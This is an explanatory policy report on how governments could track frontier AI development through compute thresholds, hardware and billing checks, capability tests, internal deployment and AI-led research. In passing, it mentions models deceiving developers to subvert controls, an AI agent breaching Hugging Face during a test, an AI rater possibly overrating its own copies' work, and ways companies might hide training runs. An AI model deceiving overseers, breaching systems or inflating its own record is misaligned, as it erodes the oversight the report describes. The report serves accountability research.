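# Government tracking of frontier AI development: computing power, models, verification and the naming of violators

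## What government tracking of frontier AI means

Government tracking of frontier AI means that a public authority regularly collects information about what the companies training the most capable AI models are building, whether they follow the rules and commitments that apply to them, and what goes wrong. Tracking does not give the authority power to approve or forbid a model. California already collects some of this information, New York starts in January 2027, and in the second half of 2026 members of the US Congress introduced several bills that would give the federal government a similar role.

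### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Such a model can write software, summarise a contract, search the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. It consists of a very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training. A computer runs text, images and other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct one, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems or following instructions.

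Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Laws often define frontier models by a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and some add a test of the company's revenue. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), also discusses definitions based on measured capabilities and the setting in which a model operates.

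Few companies work at this level because of the hardware it requires. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 of them, so a company that wants its model within four months needs tens of thousands of such chips, plus the electricity to run them. One bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Caputo (2025) points out that this scarcity helps regulators, who can track chips and energy to see which companies are scaling up, and can roughly predict the next model's capabilities from the resources that went into it. This describes a period when progress came mostly from bigger training runs.

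### Tracking, licensing, testing and enforcement

Suppose a company plans a training run larger than any before it. Training starts in March, the company's own engineers start using the model in June, and customers get it in September.

If the government only tracks, the company files a report before March and then starts training on schedule, whatever officials think of the report. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, described a voluntary "training run report" of this kind in June 2023. A company would send it to a government office, ideally a month before training, then again during training and around release. It would give the results of the company's own capability tests, the amount of compute, the number and type of chips, and where the chips are. The report would help officials prepare for the model but would not let them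 block it.

Under licensing, the company no longer controls the March date, because an activity that needs a licence may not begin until a public authority permits it. Regimes differ on which activity that is. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes one version that requires a single licence before development begins, and another that requires separate licences for different stages and actors. Under the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing regime, the company could train in March but would need approval before September. Licensing schemes usually include tracking. A 2023 framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal required developers to register information about their models, and made a licence conditional on pre-deployment testing and incident reporting.

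In pre-release testing, people outside the development team examine the trained model, so they have nothing to examine in March. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and have them test before internal use too, which in this example would move the deadline from September to June. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that a government with access to the model still needs reports, because a company's report may include tests that government staff cannot run themselves, contains facts that nobody can learn by using the model, and can arrive before training ends.

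Enforcement begins when someone breaks a rule. If the law required the March filing and the company skipped it, a regulator could impose a fine. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would go much further, letting the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

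The line between tracking and licensing is less clear in practice. The best test is probably whether officials may reject a complete and honest filing. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a national database in which developers would enter each qualifying model before release, and they ruled out licences and mandatory standards. But they also proposed fines set as a percentage of annual turnover and a duty on third-party users to verify that a model is registered, which would make an unregistered model very hard to sell. This is still tracking, because a developer gets onto the register by supplying the information, though a company unwilling to disclose it might see little difference from licensing.

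Information-sharing can also turn into approval without any new law. A preview works as a licence if the company cannot safely decline it and the government then says yes or no to the release. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, it previewed the models for the US government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this formalised government approval for public releases. Later that month the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it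 was voluntary in practice.

### Progress, compliance and incidents

A government that tracks has to decide what to ask about, and the possible objects call for different evidence.

Tracking progress means following which models are in training, what they can do and how fast that is changing. It does not involve looking for violations, since a company whose models improve quickly has done nothing wrong. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to track progress so that they know, before dangerous systems exist, when to restrain development. At a minimum, it calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for employees who blow the whistle. It also acknowledges that benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) often miss important capabilities. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, according to the Office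 of Rep. Whitesides, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to monitor how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own.

Developers hold most of this information. They know what data went into a model, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this remains undisclosed. Some of the secrecy has good reasons. For training data, the report mentions intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the models.

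Compliance can be assessed only where there is a rule to compare conduct against. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator usually establishes that an activity falls under the law, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces. With a model that a company uses only internally, the regulator may fail at the first step because it cannot independently find out that the model exists. Tracking compliance therefore requires some tracking of progress first. Different bodies can do the two jobs. The blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, uses independent assurance to verify compliance and a separate function to give the government visibility into development.

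Incidents are events in which something went wrong, or nearly did. What counts as one depends heavily on how a bill is worded. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would cover theft of a model's weights (the numbers set during training), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act excludes events inside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that the company does not offer to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so it looks as if the bill might not have covered it.

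Even a well-drafted incident-reporting rule provides incomplete information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that incident reports capture failures but not the ordinary operations that come before them. An authority that receives only these reports has no baseline, and cannot easily tell a year with few incidents from one in which incidents went unreported.

### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

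When people say that an AI company has "broken a norm", they may mean that it broke the law or that it broke its word. A large frontier developer that does not register with New York by January 1, 2027 violates the RAISE Act, and the state may take action against it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. In *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam places the accord among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards, so a signer that misses the auditor deadline has broken a promise rather than a statute.

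A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It falls between a legal requirement and a voluntary commitment, because the company writes the text itself but California now requires large developers to publish one. Whether departing from the framework is unlawful or only breaks a public commitment depends on what the statute says about following it. A tracking authority can usefully record both kinds of breach, provided it specifies which one it has found.

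### Where the idea came from

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), an early full proposal, appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI. Measuring meant gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring meant repeating the measurements to show changes. Governments would track harms from systems already in use, such as face recognition that works worse for some groups, and signs of new capabilities, including publication counts, benchmark scores and who was using large amounts of compute. They would set the objectives and keep the core data, and could contract out the rest. Without this capacity, Whittlestone and Clark predicted, new systems would take policymakers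 by surprise, hurried laws would follow, and industry would fund measurements that suited its own interests. A footnote limits governments to what an ordinary customer could find out, without privileged access to companies' internal information.

By 2023, customers could no longer learn much about how leading models were made. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI*, a July 2023 report to the UK government, adopted the 2021 definitions and surveyed existing monitoring. It found, among others, an annual review by venture capitalists, a Stanford index, a database of more than 500 models from the non-profit Epoch, and a volunteer-run collection of incidents. Several relied on whatever companies chose to publish. The institute argued that a government could do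 better because companies might trust it with commercially sensitive information, and it could compel disclosure if they did not. It suggested modest pilots: a public repository of harms, regular data on compute use, and a request that developers give notice of large training runs. It also warned that compute might become a less useful proxy for capability as methods changed.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what developers should report and to whom. The reporting is meant to raise awareness of risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough information to respond. Developers would tell only the government about current and upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, data and compute. They would also share risk assessments, safeguards, incidents and near misses with independent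 experts and other developers, but a developer would receive such information only if it contributed its own. Three of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind at the time, and it takes seriously companies' worries about leaked trade secrets, damaged reputations and legal liability. It also raises an objection that applies to any mandatory scheme, which is that companies required to disclose the results of their safety tests may run less rigorous tests. As a partial remedy, it proposes protecting companies from liability arising from what they report and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting, which independent auditors would help detect.

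These proposals leave open how much a government can measure, and whether the information is worth the cost and the risk that tracking becomes control. If the information points to a violation, someone has to establish the facts, and someone has to decide whether to name the company publicly.

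## Training compute as the quantity to measure

Governments that want to know who is building frontier models have mostly chosen to measure training compute. Officials can get an estimate before the model exists, and outsiders can partly check it. But compute is an input, so it only indirectly indicates what a model can do, which is what governments mainly care about. Since late 2024, developers have found ways to make models more capable without larger training runs, so compute has become a poorer guide to capability.

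### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, makes an early and detailed case for measuring compute by comparing it with the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI developers also need. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and nobody can take it back, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but has no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

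Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. By the paper's figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for training) draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. It needs a large building, construction permits and a grid connection. The chips come from very few suppliers. In early 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

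*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a developer can estimate roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because such runs are expensive and carefully planned. Test results are available only once the model exists, and by then someone may already have stolen it. Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer could tune a model to score badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model.

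A compute threshold also spares small firms, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million. Those figures assume a low rental price for chips and leave out staff and experiments, so the actual costs are higher.

They want compute to work only as a first filter, because its link to danger is indirect. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose. Passing the compute threshold would therefore trigger notification and testing, and the safeguards a model needs would depend on the test results. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment. Criticisms of compute thresholds should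 be judged with this role in mind, since missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure than flagging a harmless one, which causes the developer some unnecessary paperwork.

### Two ways to estimate it

One estimate starts from the model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in training, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. *UberWeb* (2026) uses the resulting formula, which is the standard approximation:

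training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, lists 15.6 trillion training tokens for it. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and 1.56 × 10^13 tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure the table attributes to Meta. The model is therefore well above a 10^25 FLOP threshold and well below a 10^26 one.

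"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only the active ones, as *UberWeb* does. One model on its list, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

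The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. According to *Llama 3 Paper*, the blogger ht0324's reading notes on Meta's paper, the company used up to 16,000 H100s at 38% to 43% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 of them perform about 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second, so 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take roughly 70 days. The time would be about 72 days at 38% utilisation and 64 days at 43%.

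An authority with both estimates can check one against the other. The developer would report the parameters and tokens, and the data centre's owner would report the chips and hours. Suppose a developer reports the Llama numbers, but the data centre's records show 16,000 chips running for 140 days. At 40% utilisation, that is about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the reported amount. The developer might have restarted after a failed run, had poor utilisation, or trained a second model without reporting it. Officials would have a reason to ask, but no proof of a violation. If the hardware estimate were ten times the reported figure, poor utilisation would not be a plausible explanation, because the chips would have had to run at 4%.

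For this to work, the records have to separate one job from another. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, citing media reports, says that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. The total hours on a company's account can therefore be many times what its latest model needed, even if the company has hidden nothing. The authority may also have to add up the compute used at several sites. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for that model, so the company trained it across more than one. If two data-centre operators each saw half of such a run, both might miss that the whole run had crossed a threshold.

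### The 2023 executive order and the Commerce proposal

The US first tried to collect these numbers through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

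The 10^26 threshold was meant for future models. Heim and Koessler wrote that, as of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model that reached it. The order also required the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly.

Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre that had fast enough internal networking and could exceed 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed, and at 40% utilisation they could finish a 10^26 run in 29 days. Meta's 16,000 chips would have been far below this threshold, yet they could have finished the same run in about six months. The list of reported clusters would therefore have missed some places where a reportable model could be trained, and officials could not have relied on it to find a company that had failed to report one.

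In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed some of the leading companies. In September it announced a proposed permanent rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule would have been part of the bureau's existing surveys of the defence industry, and companies would not have had to wait for permission. Its stated aim was to understand what the most advanced systems could do and how secure they were.

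A client alert from the law firm WSGR sets out the mechanics. The rule would have applied to any US company or individual that was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, or that planned to within six months. Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. Each would notify the bureau by email, receive a questionnaire and have 30 days to answer it. On the basis of the earlier survey, WSGR expected questions about:

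- current and planned models, and the hardware available to train them
- cybersecurity, and who controlled the model weights
- red-team results, including whether a model made chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to build
- dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or self-replication

After that, the company would report changes every quarter. If it no longer did anything the rule covered, it would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters, so that it couldn't stop reporting between large training runs.

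President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after the proposal. The survey had at least shown that the government could get answers to such questions from the main developers. The accuracy of those answers is uncertain, since the proposal, as WSGR describes it, relied on companies' own reports.

### Checking the numbers that companies report

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a study of what regulators can technically do, found the same weakness in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary arrangements. All three relied on self-reported compute. None had set up an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure was right, that a company had disclosed every relevant run, or that a developer had not split its work to stay under a threshold.

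Some of the means to measure training compute already exist. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and put cloud providers' billing records in the top category. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of the published literature, not on trials, but this one is easy to believe because a company that rents out chips by the hour already records how many a customer used, what type, for how long and how they were connected.

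In principle, a provider could warn the authority when a customer's chip-hours passed some fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Ansari describes such a proposal by Egan and Heim, which would accompany a requirement that providers establish who their customers really are. Customers could evade this by renting from several providers or in several countries, so someone would need to combine the records. Software can also help distinguish training from other work. In one test, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise the job.

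A more basic problem with relying on the cloud provider is that Google and Meta own data centres, so they would be keeping the records meant to check their own models. Sastry and colleagues note that most other major developers had partnerships with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those providers have a financial interest in the customers they would be reporting on. Billing records are still much better than nothing, because falsifying them means falsifying documents that accountants and tax authorities also use, but an authority would want the power to audit them.

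Sales records provide a check that does not rely on the developer or the company that rents it chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, registering its owner and recording each resale, with random audits to confirm that chips are at their registered locations. The register would be more useful for showing which companies could not have done a large training run than for showing which ones had. At 40% utilisation, a company with 500 H100s would need nearly 16 years to perform 10^26 operations, so officials could safely ignore it unless it also rented chips. A company with 100,000 could do it in a month, but the register would not show whether it had.

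Satellites and electricity meters have a similar limit, because they can reveal a large group of chips more easily than what the chips are doing. By Sastry and colleagues' power figure, the 16,000 chips in the Llama example would draw about 20 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. Aerial images can reveal the building, and infrared images can reveal its heat. A determined developer might hide the chips underground or inside another industrial site, though according to the paper this would probably cost a lot more. But chips use power whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training, and says regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on it.

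The most direct check would be a meter on the chip. H100s already count the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant version, and another four years before enough chips have it.

For now, a government could check companies that report their training runs reasonably well, using job records from data centres and the power to audit them. Finding a run that a large company has chosen not to report is much harder, because the company has many legitimate reasons to own the chips and use the electricity.

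### What a fixed threshold misses

Even an accurate compute figure becomes less informative over time, because developers learn to get the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a fall by a factor of a little under three each year.

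If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log(10) / log(*r*) years. At threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At sixfold, this takes about 1.3 years. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so a tenfold fall could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years. On any of these figures, a threshold that a legislature leaves unchanged for five years will miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

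Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At the threefold rate, efficiency improves tenfold over the same period. Together, these changes would cut the cost of training a given capability from $70 million to about $3.5 million in 2.1 years, putting it within reach of many more organisations.

This probably overstates how quickly small developers catch up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the efficiency gains came from. They trained small models, removed one modern improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all those tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined. Earlier work had estimated the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about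 22,000-fold.

They think most of the gap arises because the most important innovations save more compute the more of it a developer uses. The main one was the switch from an older type of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer design that language models use now. They estimate by extrapolation that, at 2023 levels of compute, this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had about 29 million parameters. But if they are right, there is no single yearly rate to write into a law, and a company with a small budget gets less from each new method than a company with a large one. That is mildly reassuring about thresholds, because the biggest spenders would stay ahead for longer than the simple arithmetic suggests.

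GPT-5 was a more awkward case because OpenAI, the biggest spender, itself used less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer.

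The difference came from post-training, the later rounds that reward a model for solving problems. Until recently, Epoch AI says, most language models had used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that taught models to reason through problems at length, which let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a developer could now match a model that had $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. These numbers are rough and vary with the benchmark. Epoch expected the effect to be temporary, because post-training was growing fast enough to soon take up a large share of total compute, and it predicted that GPT-6 would go back to using more compute.

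A government that ranked models only by training compute would have mistaken GPT-5 for a step backwards. GPT-5 also weakens the case for Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute, which they made partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That was sensible in 2024, but it would now leave out the fastest-growing part of training. The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition that includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which looks like the better choice.

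Even the broad definition leaves out compute that developers and users use after training. A model can produce many answers and choose the best, or reason for longer before it replies. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, argues that a task requiring a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to answer in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model could make up the difference this way. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper found that the EU threshold, the 2023 US order and the UK's emerging code don't address this kind of compute. A developer could also fine-tune a smaller existing model or reuse parts of one. Ansari concludes that training compute is still useful for a first screening, but that governments also need ways to track what happens to a model after training.

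### Changing the threshold, the count or the thing counted

The simplest reply is to keep revising the threshold. The 2023 order provided for this, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, though Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for doing so automatically. But there are good reasons to move it in either direction. It should fall as training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous capability will need less compute each year. But the largest runs are also growing and chips are getting cheaper, so unless the threshold rises, more and more ordinary companies will have to file reports.

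Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to follow the handful of companies at the frontier, it should rise with the largest training runs. A threshold meant to catch every model that can, for example, help someone make a pathogen should fall as training becomes more efficient, and at some point so many developers will be above it that compute no longer works as a filter. A government tracking frontier progress mostly has the first aim, so efficiency gains are less of a problem for it than for a regulator trying to keep a capability from spreading.

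Another weakness, which better accounting would address, is that nobody has fully settled what belongs in the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. According to the paper, that figure left out the cost of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped to train V3. If the law counts only the final training run, every company has a reason to move work into earlier stages.

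Casper and colleagues would have companies count all the compute used to develop a model, including compute used for discarded versions and for any larger model that served as its teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a narrower count that leaves out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues would also set a separate threshold for money, because a developer can substitute money for compute, for example by paying human writers a lot for text instead of using compute to generate it at little cost. Each company would file an itemised report that an auditor could check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.

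Two of the exemptions would need monitoring. A company could leave out open models and datasets that it got for free, unless it had recently released them itself. It could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rule doesn't penalise safety testing. Casper and colleagues admit that the boundary between safety work and work that makes a model more useful is unclear, and that companies would have an incentive to blur it. Any division of general research between models is also partly arbitrary, for example when a team spends six months on a training method that three later models use.

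That problem mostly goes away if the threshold applies to companies rather than models. Casper and colleagues mention this option, along with regulating whole families of related models, but don't develop it. A company whose total spending on AI research or total compute passed the threshold would report on everything it was building. In 2025, OpenAI's newest model probably took less compute to train than the one before, but Epoch AI estimated that the company's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. A company-level threshold would have captured that growth.

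A rule based on a company's total computing power would also be easier to check from outside. Chip sales, electricity use and billing records are better evidence of how much computing power a company has than of how much went into one model. An authority would no longer have to work out which computing job produced which model before determining that a company was covered.

The rule would miss a small company that took a powerful open model and made it more dangerous at little cost, so a government worried about that would also need a model-based threshold or a capability test. It could also cover large firms that do a lot of AI research but build nothing near the frontier, although they would only have to file a report, not delay their work. The rule also requires someone to supply the totals. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI relied on projections that a news outlet had published, and Epoch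 called them quite uncertain.

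## What to track inside a developer besides training compute

A government can know how much computing power a company has without knowing how the company uses it. Suppose two developers each run 100,000 chips. One uses most of them to answer customers' questions, while the other uses most of them to test new training methods, with thousands of copies of an unreleased model writing the code and running the experiments. The second company will probably have a much better model in a year, but if neither has started a large training run, a rule based on training compute would show no difference between them.

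A training total also leaves out the results of research. A method that halves the compute needed for the next model may come from hundreds of small experiments, all far below any threshold. To follow this progress, an authority could look at how a developer's models perform on tests, how the developer uses them internally, how much of its research is done by AI, and how it divides its computing power.

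### Capability test results

Test results come closest to what governments want to know. An evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks, such as reproducing the findings of a published paper from its code and data, and counts how many it completes. Outside groups can test a released model themselves, but only the developer has results for an unreleased one unless it gives someone else access.

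The main difficulty is that tests quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now saturate within months evaluations that were supposed to stay difficult for years. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of AI's part in its research, reports that AI systems went from a success rate of about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published papers.

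Tests of long tasks have a similar ceiling. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of its tests. If the next model could complete 40-hour tasks, the same tests might again give "at least 16", and an official comparing the two results would see no progress.

Rankings based on people's votes have no such ceiling, but they measure which model's answers people prefer. On one such ranking, the Arena leaderboard, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and OpenAI's had 1,481. The ratings work as they do in chess, so a gap of 22 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 53% of the time. The ratings show that the leading companies are close together, but they're much less useful for finding out whether a model can break into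 a computer network, since few voters will have tried that.

A score also depends on how the evaluator ran the test. Models do better with more time to reason, and a developer that doesn't want a worrying result can put less effort into the test. An authority would therefore want to know how much compute the model could use on each task, what tools it had, and whether its safeguards were switched off. Even with these details, Anthropic argues, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

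### Internal deployment

If a company's engineers start using a model in June and customers get it in September, the engineers can use the model to help develop its successor for three months before most outsiders can test it. Some models never reach customers.

For each such model, an authority could ask when staff began using it, how many people and automated agents use it, what it has permission to do, and how much compute it uses. The developer has all of this in its access logs and job records, but outsiders have almost none of it, so a regulator may not know that the model exists.

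A list of the models each company has deployed internally would not help much, because it would omit who can use each model and what the model is allowed to do. One company might give a new model to twelve safety testers, while another gives it to every engineer and lets it launch experiments on its own. Deployment dates would also be hard to compare, because one company may count from the first trial and another from the day all staff got access.

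The amount of use is more informative but harder to check. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) considers a rule that would make companies wait before using a new model internally. To confirm that no internal job was running the restricted model, an inspector would have to distinguish staff use from customer use and account for all the company's chips. Checking compliance would therefore require records of compute, even though the rule doesn't mention it.

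Two bills in Congress would give the government some of this information. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes what each would require. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's public safety framework to explain how the company reviews risk assessments before it uses a model internally. The company would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, stating whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that never leave the company, including any that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

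These duties concern risks and incidents. An official could learn from them that a company was using a model and considered it safe, but not whether the model did 5% of the research or half.

### The share of AI research done by AI

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of models, led under 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August. These figures cover work that Claude leads under human supervision, a level Anthropic calls AL4. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

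There is good reason to want an outside check when a company uses an AI model to rate how much AI contributed to its work. The model might overrate work done by another copy of itself, or give a generous rating because an AI wrote the task's record and described the AI's part in detail. If the company changes the rating model between two measurements, some of any increase may come from that change. The company also chooses what counts as one piece of work and how to weigh a day of debugging against the idea for a new training method.

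A high figure may impress investors, but it may also bring Anthropic under stricter rules of its own. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a new passage from the documents for Anthropic's planned share offering. The company wrote on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Whether those rules apply therefore depends partly on how Anthropic measures its own research.

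The wording of the measure matters a lot too. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. This is compatible with the figure of 26% a month earlier, because if an engineer chooses a question, designs the experiment and has Claude write all the code, the work counts towards the 90% but presumably not the 26%. A developer required by law to report "the share of research done by AI" could give either number.

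Neither number shows how much faster research is going. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. Research would then take 74% as long as before, making it 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI took over 90% of the work in this way, research would be ten times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude is running extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, or if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips. An authority would do well to ask for a measure of results as well as the share, such as how much less compute the company now needs to train a model as good as last year's.

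Checking the ratings would be fairly simple. An auditor could draw a few hundred tasks at random and have experienced researchers rate them without seeing Anthropic's answers. If the researchers arrived at 12%, Anthropic would need to explain why its own figure was different. But the auditor would need a record of which person or AI system had started each piece of work.

### How a developer divides its computing power

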